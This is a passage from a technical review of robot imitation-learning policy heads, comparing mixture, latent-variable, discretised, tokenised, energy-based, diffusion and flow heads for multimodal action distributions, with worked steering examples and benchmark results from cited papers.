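Their simulated robot had to follow up to five written instructions in a row. It completed 2.64 on average when a separate yes-or-no output opened and closed the gripper, and 2.45 when the mixture included the gripper command. A mixture over a continuous range is evidently a poor fit for a choice between two values. They did not compare the mixture with a single Gaussian, so their study, like Mandlekar and colleagues', does not show how much the mixture helped.

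### Conditional Trajectory Peaks

*Conditional Trajectory Peaks* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests the mixture's contribution directly. It uses a mixture in which each component describes a complete action chunk, so the policy cannot switch between modes within a chunk. A head with a separate mixture at every time step can pick left at one step and right at the next. If it drew each of 16 steps independently from two equally likely modes, all 16 would agree in only about one of every 33,000 chunks.

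Wu and colleagues attribute the merging of components to their interchangeability. Nothing in the loss assigns a component to a particular mode, so early in training several can move to the same dominant group of demonstrations. To counter this, the researchers add an overlap penalty for each pair of components:

αᵢ αⱼ exp[−dᵢⱼ / (2(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))]

Here dᵢⱼ is the mean squared difference between the two centres. The penalty is large when two components both have substantial weight and are close together relative to their widths. Training can reduce it by moving them apart or by lowering the weight of one, so a spare component does not have to represent a mode that is absent from the demonstrations.

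The steering example shows why this could help. With centres at −0.1 and 0.1 and widths near 1, the likelihood alone hardly separated the components. If the penalty has the same weight as the likelihood, it adds a gradient of about 0.025, roughly 70 times the likelihood's own. It still can't separate identical components, because its gradient is zero when the centres coincide.

The method is also meant to keep the robot on the same route from one query to the next. Component 1 may represent the left route at one query and the right route at the next, so the policy compares the unexecuted part of the old chunk with the start of each new candidate and favours a close match. It drops this preference if another candidate has a much higher new probability, or if no candidate matches well.

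Wu and colleagues added these parts one at a time on Push-T, scoring how much of the target the block covered:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| One candidate | 77.3% |
| Four candidates | 80.3% |
| Four candidates with the overlap penalty | 85.7% |
| The same, with matching between queries | 91.4% |

Three extra candidates alone added only 3 points. The overlap penalty added 5.4, which supports the claim that redundant components were an obstacle. The matching step added 5.7 without changing the trained network. On another simulated task, aligning objects, going from one candidate to four raised success from 69.2% to 79.7%. The 95% interval for that gain is 0.3 to 21.1 percentage points, so the benefit could be very small.

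The comparison with other methods is weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues, who work at the robotics company Magiclab, reran the competing methods on Push-T themselves. In their rerun, Diffusion Policy, which produces an action by removing noise in repeated steps, scored 87.9%, higher than the mixture without matching but lower than the full method. However, they also list scores of 95% and 91% from the original Diffusion Policy paper, so the ranking depends on the rerun. The difference in speed is much clearer. On the same graphics card, one query took about 1 millisecond with the mixture and 903 milliseconds with Diffusion Policy at 100 steps.

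They also tried a real task with two valid outcomes, placing an object on either of two plates, and recorded 150 demonstrations for each plate. The robot succeeded in all 50 trials, choosing the left plate 31 times and the right plate 19 times, and never headed for the space between them. Fifty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The policy selects candidates by their probabilities rather than drawing them at random, so the variety probably came from small differences between trials that changed which of two nearly equal weights was larger. The researchers did not run a regression policy on this task, so the trial doesn't show that one would have failed.

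### Latent variables as a continuous mixture

A conditional variational autoencoder, or CVAE, has a continuous range of components instead of a short list. It adds a latent variable z, a set of numbers that the policy receives alongside the observation. The action distribution is

p(a | o) = ∫ p(z | o) · p(a | z, o) dz

This is the mixture formula with an integral in place of the sum. The prior p(z | o) acts as the weights, and each value of z corresponds to one component.

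Two networks learn together. An encoder, which only runs during training, sees the demonstrated action and outputs a distribution q(z | a, o) over latent values. A decoder f receives the observation and a value of z from that distribution, and tries to reproduce the action. No demonstrated action is available once the robot is running, so the policy has to get z from the prior. The training loss therefore includes a penalty that keeps the encoder's distribution close to the prior:

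loss = E[ℓ(f(z, o), a)] + β · KL(q(z | a, o) ‖ p(z | o))

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

In the steering example, the encoder could assign negative values of z to drivers who went left and positive values to those who went right. The decoder would then not have to average −1 and +1. But the decoder is normally a continuous function of z, so its output must pass through the crash range as z goes from negative to positive. If the output rises by 10 for each unit of z near zero, values of z between −0.05 and 0.05 produce commands between −0.5 and 0.5. Samples from a standard Gaussian prior fall in that range of z about 4% of the time.

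Mees and colleagues combined a mixture head with a latent variable, a discrete code for the robot's overall plan. They argue that a decoder conditioned on the plan can concentrate on unimodal behaviour. Two older methods in their comparison give some support for this. When both used the same type of relative movement commands, the policy without a latent plan completed an average of 1.11 instructions in a row, and the one with a latent plan completed 1.82.

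ACT, short for Action Chunking with Transformers, is the policy that Zhao and colleagues trained to slot a battery into a remote control. It is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) over action chunks, with a standard Gaussian prior on the latent variable z. When the robot is running, ACT sets z to the prior's mean, zero, instead of sampling it. ACT therefore gives one output per observation, as a regression head does, although it averages overlapping chunks afterwards.

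The latent variable can still affect what ACT learns. Zhao and colleagues trained ACT with and without the CVAE objective. On scripted demonstrations, which always follow the same procedure, the objective made almost no difference. On human demonstrations in simulation, success fell from 35.3% to 2% without it. This may be because z accounts for differences between demonstrations during training, so the decoder doesn't have to average over them.

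That does not guarantee a good action at z = 0. If the encoder places drivers who pass on the left at negative values and drivers who pass on the right at positive ones, zero is the boundary between them, and the decoder may output a command that hits the obstacle. If the encoder places one common behavior near zero, the output can be good. The training loss doesn't determine which arrangement the encoder learns.

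### How much information the latent variable needs

Datres and colleagues worked out how much z must reveal about the demonstrated action for the decoder to recover its mode. If an observation has K equally likely modes and the decoder always reproduces the right one, then

I(A; Z | S) ≥ log K

where S is the observation and I(A; Z | S) is the information that z carries about the action beyond what the observation already shows. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Two modes need 0.69 nats, four need 1.39 and sixteen need 2.77.

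The observation is the same for all K modes, so the decoder can learn which one the demonstrator used only from z. Identifying one of K equally likely modes takes log K nats. Since z cannot carry more information about the mode than about the whole action, it must carry at least log K nats about the action. The requirement is lower if the decoder may sometimes pick the wrong mode. At a 10% error rate, it is 0.37 nats for two modes and 0.95 nats for four.

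The penalty in the CVAE loss makes this information costly. Averaged over the data, the KL term is at least as large as I(A; Z | S), so every nat adds at least β to the loss. Training always has the alternative of ignoring z, which makes the penalty zero and leaves some reconstruction error C. The best solution cannot have a higher loss than that, so

I(A; Z | S) ≤ C/β

As β grows, the latent variable can carry less information. Once it carries less than log K, it can no longer distinguish all the modes, and when it carries none, the decoder is just a regression head.

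Datres and colleagues varied β on two of their navigation tasks, Circle with two routes and Sequential with four:

| Task | β | Information about the mode (nats) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.001 | 0.69 | 76.6% |
| Circle | 0.01 | 0.69 | 96.5% |
| Circle | 0.1 | 0.57 | 90.1% |
| Circle | 0.31 | 0.11 | 17.4% |
| Circle | 0.62 | 0 | 0% |
| Sequential | 0.001 | 1.39 | 91.8% |
| Sequential | 0.01 | 1.27 | 93.8% |
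| Sequential | 0.02 | 0.86 | 72.8% |
| Sequential | 0.04 | 0 | 0% |

Success disappears along with the information, at values of β well below the theoretical limits for a 10% error rate, which are 1.25 for Circle and 0.365 for Sequential. Those limits assume that z could remove all the reconstruction error, but in practice it removes only part. On Circle, using z lowered the error from 0.459 to 0.292 and required 0.667 nats, a reduction of 0.25 per nat. Once β exceeds about 0.25, that solution has a higher loss than ignoring z. On Sequential, the reduction was only 0.0275 per nat, which is consistent with the total collapse at β = 0.04. Datres and colleagues suggest estimating this threshold from one run with a low β, then setting β to half of it.

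A very small β can also cause failures. On Circle with β = 0.001, the decoder always recovered the right route from the encoder's values of z, yet almost a quarter of the runs failed. This was probably because the encoder's values had drifted away from the prior, so a random draw often gave the decoder a z unlike those used in training. Mees and colleagues describe the same trade-off in their language-following robot. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the average number of completed instructions from 2.64 to 2.10, which they attribute to the decoder not using the latent plan.

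Datres and colleagues conclude that ACT's default β of 10 is "likely to produce unimodal policies". This almost certainly holds on their Circle task, where C/β would be 0.046 nats, about 7% of the amount needed for two modes. They did not test β = 10 on that task, but every β they tried from 0.62 to 4.99 failed completely.

The result is less certain to hold for ACT on its original tasks, because the limit depends on C, which depends on the units of the actions and on whether the code sums or averages errors over a chunk. A chunk contains 1,400 numbers, so summing makes the reconstruction error 1,400 times larger than averaging does, and a β of 10 becomes a mild penalty. Zhao and colleagues' result is also hard to explain if z carried no information, because removing the CVAE objective should then have made little difference. The latent variable may have carried a little information about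 something other than the mode, such as timing. In any case, ACT cannot choose different sides of an obstacle from the same observation, because it always sets z to zero at test time.

The limit C/β applies to penalties that compare the encoder's output with the prior separately for each demonstration. Some CVAE variants compare only the overall distribution of latent values, so different modes can keep separate regions without being penalized. The difficulty is then getting the prior to supply values from those regions. Datres and colleagues tested one such variant on Push-T from images. The final overlap between the block and its target, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0004 with a fixed Gaussian prior and 0.75 with a prior that depended on the observation, plus a penalty that matched latent values to observations. The decoder reproduced demonstrations about equally well in both cases when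 given the encoder's values, so a low reconstruction error is weak evidence of how such a policy will act without the encoder.

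## Discretised heads

A discretised head divides the range of each number in an action into intervals called bins and outputs a probability for every bin, which makes predicting an action a classification problem. The probabilities can form two separate peaks, so the head can represent drivers who pass on either side of the obstacle. The main difficulty is keeping the choice of side consistent across the many numbers that make up a robot's action.

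### From regression to classification

Dividing the steering range of −1.5 to 1.5 into 256 equal bins makes each bin 3/256, or about 0.012, wide. For training, engineers replace each demonstrated command with the number of the bin it falls in. When the policy picks a bin, the vehicle carries out the command at the bin's centre, so the rounding error is at most half a bin's width, or about 0.006.

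The usual loss is cross-entropy. If demonstrators use bin k with frequency qₖ and the network gives it probability pₖ, the average loss is

−Σₖ qₖ log pₖ = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The entropy H(q) depends only on the demonstrations, so minimising the loss minimises the forward KL divergence, which is lowest when p equals q. Minimising the same divergence spreads a single Gaussian across the obstacle, but a list of bin probabilities can match any histogram, including one with an empty middle. If half the commands are −1 and half are +1, the lowest possible loss is log 2, or 0.69, which the head reaches by giving each of those two bins a probability of 0.5. Moving a tenth of the probability to bins over the obstacle raises the loss to 0.80.

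The bins are fixed, so their centres cannot merge and their widths cannot shrink towards zero, as those of mixture components can. But a large network can still memorise one bin for each recorded image.

Cross-entropy ignores the distance between bins, so it penalises a near miss as much as a command on the wrong side of the road. The network has to learn from the data that neighbouring bins mean similar commands. Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* that their network did learn this. For 88% of the bins, the most similar internal vector belonged to a direct neighbour. Giving partial credit for nearby bins and limiting the head's confidence together raised the network's success rate on RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, by only 2.1 percentage points.

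Rounding actions to discrete values leaves an error even when the network fits the data perfectly, and this error can compound over a long run (*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, 2026). In practice it seems to be a minor problem. With 512 bins per dimension, Yi and colleagues found roughly similar prediction errors for discretised and continuous heads, and the differences in error did not consistently match differences in task success.

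### From probabilities to a command

The policy can sample a bin, take the most probable one, or compute the expected value, Σₖ pₖcₖ, where cₖ is the centre of bin k. The expected value changes smoothly and isn't restricted to bin centres. But like the mean of a mixture, it averages the two modes that the head has correctly learned, and if they are equally probable, the vehicle hits the obstacle.

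Taking the most probable bin avoids the average, but the output can jump from one side to the other, as it can with a mixture. With the original spread of commands, each group of drivers covers about 51 bins, and even the most probable bin has a probability of only 2.3%. When the groups are nearly equal, small errors in the probabilities can therefore determine which side is chosen.

### What goes wrong when bins are independent

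A robot arm's action often has seven dimensions. With 256 bins in each, there are about 7 × 10¹⁶ (256⁷) possible combinations, too many for a network to output a probability for each. A common solution is to output a separate list of 256 probabilities for each dimension, which takes only 1,792 numbers. But even if every list is exactly right, the combined action can be wrong, because the lists don't record which values occur together.

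If half the drivers swerve at full speed and the other half brake and keep straight, a policy that samples steering and braking separately will drive straight at full speed a quarter of the time. *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) shows the same effect in a simulated arcade claw machine, where the policy sees a picture of toys and picks a point to grab. With independent bins for the two coordinates, some of the sampled points lay outside every toy.

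Action chunks make this much worse. Say a chunk has ten steering commands, and demonstrators either steer left at all ten steps or right at all ten, equally often. If the policy samples each step separately, the probability that all ten agree is

2 · (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512

so 99.8% of chunks mix the two modes. Even if 95% of drivers go right, 40% of chunks contain at least one command from each side. Mixing can also bring back the averaging that the bins were meant to prevent, because a vehicle responds to the sum of its steering over time. With an even split, the average command over the ten steps falls in the crash range, between −0.5 and 0.5, in 89% of chunks.

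A bigger network can't fix this. The best independent head has a loss of 10 log 2, or 6.9, on these chunks, while a head that represented the two complete sequences would have a loss of log 2, or 0.69. The entire difference arises because the independent head can't represent which commands go together.

Taking the most probable bin at each step gives a consistent chunk if the same mode leads throughout, but it isn't reliable in general. In the earlier example of three routes, it gives the same undemonstrated chunk as the median, (1, 1, 1). Yi and colleagues saw a related problem on Push-T, where the relative probabilities of two separate movements changed along the chunk, so the leading mode could change partway through.

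They call this "factorization error" and tested three ways of producing 24-step chunks on RoboCasa:

| Method | Success without guidance | Success with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| All bins predicted separately, in one pass | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| One time step after another | 42.8% | 48.3% |
| All bins revised over several passes | 52.3% | 53.9% |

The third method, discrete flow, starts with random or blank bins and predicts the whole chunk repeatedly. Each pass takes the current version of the chunk as input, so the steps can gradually become consistent with one another. Compared with a single pass, this reduced the number of incompatible modes per chunk by a factor of 5.28.

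Guidance sharpens the probabilities. During training, engineers sometimes hide the observation, so that the head also learns p(k), how common bin k is in general. The policy then uses

p_guided(k) ∝ p(k | o)^(1+λ) · p(k)^(−λ)

with λ = 2 in the table. If two bins are equally common in general, guidance turns a 60/40 split into 77/23, so the choices at different steps agree more often. It also favours actions that are rare elsewhere in the data. If left turns are half as common overall as right turns, an even split at the obstacle becomes 80/20 in favour of left. Pearce and colleagues found that guidance made their diffusion policies worse for this reason, so the large gain on RoboCasa may not carry over to other tasks.

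Yi and colleagues conclude that discretised heads consistently beat regression when both use a single pass, but on RoboCasa this holds only with guidance. Without it, the discretised head succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.8% for regression. They argue that inconsistent choices explain the low score. If so, mixing modes did more damage on these tasks than averaging them.

### Predicting one token after another

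Language models avoid the independence problem by writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and reading what they have written before choosing the next. A policy can treat bins as tokens and do the same. Such an autoregressive head represents the probability of a chunk z₁, …, z_L as

p(z₁, …, z_L | o) = Πⱼ p(zⱼ | o, z₁, …, zⱼ₋₁)

In the ten-step example, the first token is left or right with equal probability. Once the policy has chosen left, the head gives left a probability close to 1 at every later step. The loss is log 2 for the first token and nearly zero for the other nine, which is the lowest possible. Predicting the tokens one at a time involves no approximation, because any joint distribution can be written as a product of conditional distributions.

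Predicting action tokens one at a time is slow. Ten steps of a seven-dimensional action require 70 predictions, each of which has to wait for the one before it. A robot with 14 joints and 50 actions a second needs 700 tokens for one second of movement. Errors can also accumulate, because each token depends on the ones before it. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being bad, about half of all 700-token chunks contain at least one bad token.

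Predicting several tokens together can save time. In the RoboCasa comparison, the autoregressive head predicted all the dimensions of a time step at once, so it needed 24 passes instead of one for each number. It predicted the dimensions within a step independently of each other, which may be one reason it did worse than discrete flow.

### Clusters with a continuous correction

*Behavior Transformers* keeps the dimensions together by making each class a complete action. The method has four steps:

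1. An algorithm called k-means groups all the actions in the dataset into k clusters and records each cluster's centre.
2. Each demonstrated action becomes a cluster number plus an offset, which is the difference between the action and the centre.
3. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, reads the recent observations and predicts a probability and an offset for each cluster. The offset loss applies only to the cluster that contains the demonstrated action.
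4. When the robot is running, the policy samples a cluster and adds the predicted offset to its centre.

With two clusters in the steering example, the centres would be near −1 and +1, and the offsets would stay within 0.3 of zero. The offset allows precise control with few clusters, and the simulated tasks needed only 24 to 64.

The cluster probabilities may not match the demonstrated proportions, because the method uses focal loss, −(1 − p)^γ log p, instead of plain cross-entropy. Focal loss puts more weight on actions to which the network assigns low probability. With γ = 2, a common setting, the loss for a 90/10 split is lowest when the network predicts about 69/31. The policy would then choose the rarer mode about three times as often as the demonstrators did.

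The clearest test was the block-pushing task, with 1,000 demonstrations from a scripted controller that chose the first block and its target at random. The policy pushed both blocks to targets in 71% of 1,000 runs. Six other methods, including regression, a variational autoencoder and nearest-neighbour lookup, never did. The policy started with the red block 54% of the time and the green block 46%, close to the even split in the demonstrations.

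The other methods lacked both the clusters and the transformer, so their zeros don't isolate the effect of clustering. When the researchers kept the clusters but replaced the transformer with a simpler network, the score also fell to zero. Removing only the clusters is a fairer test, and it cut the full method's success on this task to a quarter. Replacing the k-means clusters with uniform bins kept 96% of the full method's score, so having discrete choices evidently mattered more than where the boundaries lay.

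In a driving task from the same paper, regression succeeded on multimodal data. Half of the demonstrations went left around a block of buildings and half went right. The regression policy reached the goal in 98% of runs by always going right, while the clustered policy succeeded equally often and used both routes.

Clustering can also fail to separate modes. Pearce and colleagues note that the offset still averages the actions within each cluster. Suppose drivers pass a thin post with steering commands of −0.2 or +0.2, but most of the dataset is sharper turns. K-means could put both commands in one cluster centred near 0, and the policy would hit the post. More clusters reduce this risk but make the classification harder to learn.

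Even so, the method was the best or within noise of the best on every task in Yang's 2026 comparison of eight heads. But Yang's diffusion policy completed none of the full Kitchen runs, while a published diffusion policy completed all of them on the same installation, so the ranking is weak evidence of how the method compares with well-tuned diffusion heads.

### Learned codes

K-means works poorly on long action chunks, because distances between lists of hundreds of numbers don't reliably show which movements are alike. Lee, Wang and colleagues therefore trained a network to learn the classes in *Behavior Generation with Latent Actions* (2024). Their method, VQ-BeT, uses vector quantisation (VQ), which replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list.

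An encoder compresses an action or chunk into a vector x. The method finds the closest entry to x, e₁, in a learned list called a codebook, then finds the closest entry to the remainder x − e₁, e₂, in a second codebook. A decoder reconstructs the action from e₁ + e₂. The first entry captures the general type of movement, and the second refines it. With 16 entries in each codebook, the pairs can represent 256 movements, but the policy only outputs 32 probabilities, one per entry.

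Once the codebooks are fixed, a transformer learns to predict the two codes from recent observations. It also predicts a continuous offset, as in *Behavior Transformers*. If it predicts the codes separately, it can combine a first code from one movement with a second code from another. Lee and colleagues report that predicting the second code after the first was important on the real robot, although it lowered performance in a simulated kitchen.

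When no goal was specified, VQ-BeT did better than regression, *Behavior Transformers* and two versions of Diffusion Policy on five of seven simulated tasks. On Push-T, VQ-BeT achieved a final overlap of 0.78 between the block and its target, compared with 0.39 for *Behavior Transformers* and 0.74 for the better diffusion version. On two-part real-world tasks, VQ-BeT succeeded in 19 of 30 trials, Diffusion Policy in 11 and regression in 7.

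VQ-BeT's lead over Diffusion Policy on the real robot probably doesn't come from handling multiple modes better. In one of the three tasks, the robot had to close a fridge and a toaster oven in either order. VQ-BeT succeeded 5 times out of 10, Diffusion Policy 6 and regression 4. VQ-BeT did close the doors in both orders, so it had kept both modes. Its whole lead came from the other two tasks, in which the robot put a can into an appliance and then closed the door.

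On the robot's own computer, VQ-BeT took 0.2 seconds to choose an action, compared with 5.2 seconds for Diffusion Policy. The difference mattered because the robot moved imprecisely, so the researchers had to query the policy after every action.

### Compressed action tokens

Autoregressive heads have a further problem at high control rates. When a robot receives 50 commands a second, each is nearly identical to the one before, so a network can get a low loss by copying the previous token. In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a small transformer that had to draw a smooth curve through four given points. As they increased the number of samples per curve from 25 to 800, keeping the curves the same, the error rose steeply, and eventually the network repeated the first value.

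Their solution, also called FAST, is to compress the chunk before the network learns to predict it:

1. Rescale each action dimension so that nearly all values lie between −1 and 1.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which describes a sequence as a sum of waves, from slow to fast. JPEG image compression uses the same transform.
3. Multiply the size of each wave by 10 and round it to a whole number, which turns most of the fast waves into zeros.
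4. List the numbers with the slowest waves first, and merge frequent combinations into single tokens, as language models do with common letter sequences.

The policy predicts these tokens one after another, and reversing the steps recovers the actions.

In the ten-step steering example, a chunk of ten −1s has only one non-zero component, the constant one. With the standard scaling of the transform, its value is −√10, or about −3.16, which becomes −32 after step 3. A chunk of ten +1s becomes +32. The first number in the list now encodes the choice between left and right, which previously took ten separate commands. Reversing the procedure gives −1.012 for each left command instead of −1, a small rounding error. However, each number in the list now affects every command in the chunk, which complicates blocking unsafe tokens.

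On a shirt-folding dataset with 14 action dimensions and 50 actions a second, FAST reduced one second of movement from 700 tokens to 53. Policies trained with ordinary bins made no progress on folding shirts or clearing a table, while those trained with FAST learned both tasks.

Pertsch and colleagues, most of whom work at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, also compared FAST with the company's π₀ model, which generates continuous actions by flow matching. The two performed about equally well on a broad set of tasks, and the FAST version took a fifth of the computing time to train. On the robot, however, it took about 750 milliseconds to plan one second of movement, compared with 100 for the flow version. If each token took the same time to generate, 700 uncompressed tokens would take roughly 9 to 17 seconds.

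### Tokens in large robot models

Vision-language-action models start from a network trained on images and text, then learn to control robots. Early examples such as RT-2 and OpenVLA binned each action dimension separately at each time step, as *ActionPiece* (2026) describes. Representing actions as tokens was convenient because the network already predicted text as tokens. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that tokens require no change to the network's design and let engineers use the same loss for robot and web data.

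Many developers have since moved to continuous heads. According to *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026), more recent models pass the network's internal features to a separate diffusion or flow component that generates the actions. Yi and colleagues also describe continuous generative heads as the choice in most current models. They say this is because continuous values avoid rounding, and because researchers expect these heads to be more precise and to capture more of the variety in the data. However, their own results count against the expected gain in precision.

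Speed is another reason. In π₀, a component with 300 million parameters refines the whole chunk in 10 passes, while the FAST version runs a language model with 2 billion parameters once for each of 30 to 60 tokens.

Some developers have returned to regression. OpenVLA-OFT replaces OpenVLA's action tokens with a regression head trained on absolute error. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) includes this design among four representative types of action head, alongside FAST and two flow-based designs.

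Some recent models still predict action tokens. *M2Tok* (2026) presents a model for two-armed robots that predicts the left arm's tokens and then the right arm's, so the right arm's movement can depend on what the left arm will do. *FASTer* (2025) reduces the delay by predicting tokens in blocks. One reason to keep tokens is that they can help a policy follow language instructions. On a varied set of tabletop tasks, Pertsch and colleagues found that the flow version of π₀ often ignored its instructions, while the FAST version followed them more closely.

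Some models use tokens as a training signal for the main network and a continuous head to generate the movement. *X-Tokenizer* (2026) argues that this helps only if the tokens carry meaningful information about the action.

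## Diffusion, flow and energy-based heads

Many robot models now use continuous heads instead of tokens. These heads start from random noise and refine it into an action over several steps. Engineers train them with squared error, the same loss that makes a regression head steer into the obstacle, yet one trained head can send the first vehicle left and the next one right. This is easier to understand by looking at energy-based heads, an older kind that scores actions instead of producing them.

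### Scoring actions and searching for a good one

*Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (2021) replaces the usual function from observation to action with an energy function E(o, a), which takes both as input and returns a single number. Low energy means that the action suits the observation. The policy's output is the action with the lowest energy,

â = argmin over a of E(o, a)

and the robot finds it by trying many candidates or by following the slope of the energy downhill.

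In the steering example, the energy would have one valley at −1, another at +1 and a ridge between them at the obstacle. A search should end in one of the valleys. As with a mixture, the output can jump from one side to the other even though the energy changes smoothly. For example, if E = (a² − 1)² − o·a, where o is the vehicle's sideways offset, the right-hand valley is slightly deeper when o is positive and the left-hand one when o is negative. As o rises through zero, the lowest point switches from −1 to +1.

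Training an energy function is harder than using one. Chi and colleagues write the corresponding action distribution as

p(a | o) = exp(−E(o, a)) / Z(o)

where Z(o) adds up exp(−E) over every possible action so that the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute that sum exactly for a realistic robot, so training estimates it from N wrong actions ã₁, …, ã_N:

loss = −log [ exp(−E(o, a)) / (exp(−E(o, a)) + Σⱼ exp(−E(o, ãⱼ))) ]

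Training lowers the energy of the demonstrated action a and raises the energy of randomly chosen "wrong" actions. Some of these will fall in the other valid cluster, but demonstrations from that cluster lower its energy again, so the energy function keeps a minimum in each cluster.

Random wrong actions help training only if some of them land near the right ones, which is easy with one steering command and very hard with a robot arm. Pearce and colleagues trained an energy-based head with 256 random wrong actions per training example. To choose an action, it searched 16,000 random candidates and refined them three times. It worked reasonably well on their claw machine, where an action has two numbers. On a simulated kitchen arm, where an action has nine, it occasionally completed two tasks and never more. A random candidate has a one-in-a-billion chance of falling in the correct tenth of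 the range in all nine dimensions, so only about one search in 60,000 would start with such a candidate.

In principle, following the gradient of the energy copes better with many dimensions. Pearce and colleagues tried that too, improving each wrong action with 100 small steps during training, but could not get it to work well in any of their environments. As the energy function improved, the wrong actions moved closer to right ones, so the training target kept shifting. Each pass through the kitchen data took 142 seconds, compared with 2 for a diffusion head, and choosing one action took half a second.

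Chi and colleagues also found training unstable. The loss fell smoothly, but the predicted actions did not become more accurate, and success rates rose and fell from one saved version of the network to the next. On a real robot, someone would have to test many versions to find a good one. Both groups were proposing diffusion as the alternative, so they may have tuned the energy-based heads less thoroughly than their own diffusion models.

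### How diffusion and flow heads learn

Diffusion avoids the troublesome sum Z(o) by learning the slope of the energy instead of the energy itself. Taking the logarithm of the formula for p(a | o) and differentiating with respect to the action gives

∇ₐ log p(a | o) = −∇ₐ E(o, a)

Z(o) disappears because it doesn't depend on a. The left-hand side, known as the score, points towards more probable actions. A diffusion head learns it indirectly, by learning to remove noise. Each training step has three parts:

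1. Take an observation o and its demonstrated action chunk a from the dataset.
2. Pick a noise level k at random, draw Gaussian noise ε of the same size as the chunk, and mix them: a_k = √ᾱ_k · a + √(1 − ᾱ_k) · ε. The number ᾱ_k is close to 1 at low noise levels and close to 0 at high ones.
3. Have the network predict ε from o, a_k and k, and adjust it to reduce the squared error |ε − ε_θ(o, a_k, k)|².

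When the robot is running, the policy starts with pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise that the network predicts. The standard sampler also adds a little fresh noise at each step. The result after the last step is the action chunk.

The procedure needs no examples of wrong actions. Like discrete flow, it refines all the numbers in a chunk together, which helps keep the commands consistent. Because it forms the action gradually, engineers can also impose constraints along the way.

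Running the whole network many times is slow, so Chi and colleagues ran the image encoder once per query and repeated only the denoising part. They trained with 100 noise levels but used a sampler called DDIM, which can skip levels, to produce a chunk in 10 steps. This took 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia 3080 graphics card.

Flow matching uses a simpler path from noise to action. For a noise sample z and a demonstrated action a, training picks a time t between 0 and 1 and computes

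x = t·a + (1 − t)·z

so x is pure noise at t = 0 and the demonstrated action at t = 1. The network receives o, x and t and learns to predict the velocity a − z, again with squared error. To act, the policy draws a random z and follows the predicted velocity from t = 0 to t = 1 in small steps. The starting point is the only random part.

### Why squared error no longer averages the modes

The network that minimises squared error still predicts a mean. But its input now includes the noisy action x, so the mean covers only the demonstrated actions that could have produced x, weighted by how likely each one is. A regression head's input has no such information about which side the demonstrator chose.

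In the steering example, this mean has an exact formula. Ignore the spread within each cluster, so that a is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let z come from a standard Gaussian. If a is +1, then x has a Gaussian distribution with centre t and standard deviation 1 − t. If a is −1, the centre is −t. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the odds in favour of +1 is 2tx/(1 − t)², which makes the expected action

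â = tanh(tx / (1 − t)²)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to +1 and is zero at zero. Since a − z equals (a − x)/(1 − t), the best velocity prediction is (â − x)/(1 − t), which moves x towards the expected action â.

At t = 0 the formula gives zero for every x. Pure noise carries no information about the demonstrator's choice, so the network predicts the average command, which hits the obstacle. The formula becomes steeper as t increases, reaching tanh(2x) at t = 0.5 and tanh(90x) at t = 0.9, where even a small positive or negative x gives a prediction close to +1 or −1. The table shows the paths from two starting points, +0.5 and −0.5.

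| t | x, starting at +0.5 | Predicted action | x, starting at −0.5 | Predicted action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.17 | −0.40 | −0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.66 | −0.40 | −0.66 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 1.00 | −0.68 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Both points drift towards the obstacle at first, because the early prediction is close to the average, and then separate. The starting noise therefore determines the mode. Positive noise leads to the right-hand side because the points follow the averaged velocities. Training did not impose this pairing, since a noise value of 0.5 was as likely to accompany a left turn as a right turn.

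A sampler that starts at exactly zero stays there, because the expected action is tanh(0) = 0 and the velocity is zero at every t, so the vehicle drives into the obstacle. A random draw has no chance of being exactly zero, but samples that start close to zero move toward one side very late. Starting from 0.01, x is 0.008 at t = 0.5, 0.15 at t = 0.75 and 0.66 at t = 0.9. A small error by the network in the final steps could change which side such a sample ends on, or leave it in the middle.

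The standard diffusion sampler adds fresh noise at each step, which would push a sample off the exact midpoint. Chi and colleagues name both this noise and the random start as sources of variety in their policy's actions.

The flow sampler's collision rate also depends on the number of steps. With one step, the sampler follows the initial velocity, 0 − z, all the way to zero, so it outputs the average command from every starting point, as regression does. With two equal steps, it outputs tanh(z) and hits the obstacle 42% of the time. The collision rate falls to about 4% with four steps and 0.01% with ten. These rates are for a network that has learned the formula perfectly.

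### Why smooth samplers produce in-between actions

A real network can only approximate the steep parts of that formula. The limit is the Lipschitz constant L of the whole sampler, which means that a change in the starting noise changes the final action by at most L times as much.

As with the latent-variable decoder, the output of a sampler that uses both sides of the obstacle has to cross the crash range as the noise varies, so a band of noise values at least 1/L wide produces collisions. If the sampler uses the two sides equally, the band lies in the middle of the Gaussian, and at least about 4% of samples hit the obstacle with L = 10, or about 0.4% with L = 100. If only 5% of samples go left, the band lies in the tail, and the minimum for L = 10 drops to about 1%.

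Datres and colleagues prove a general version for any number of modes and dimensions:

L · B ≥ (N − 1) · (Δ/2) · φ(Φ⁻¹(τ))

B is the fraction of samples that belong to no mode, N is the number of modes that each receive more than a fraction τ of the samples, and Δ is the gap between modes. Φ⁻¹(τ) is the point below which a standard Gaussian has probability τ, and φ is the Gaussian's density at that point.

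In the steering example, Δ is 1.4. With L = 10 and nearly half the samples in each mode, the bound implies that at least 2.8% of actions lie between the clusters. The direct calculation gives 5.6%, including the 4% in the crash range. The bound is only half as large because the proof counts the noise next to only one of the two modes.

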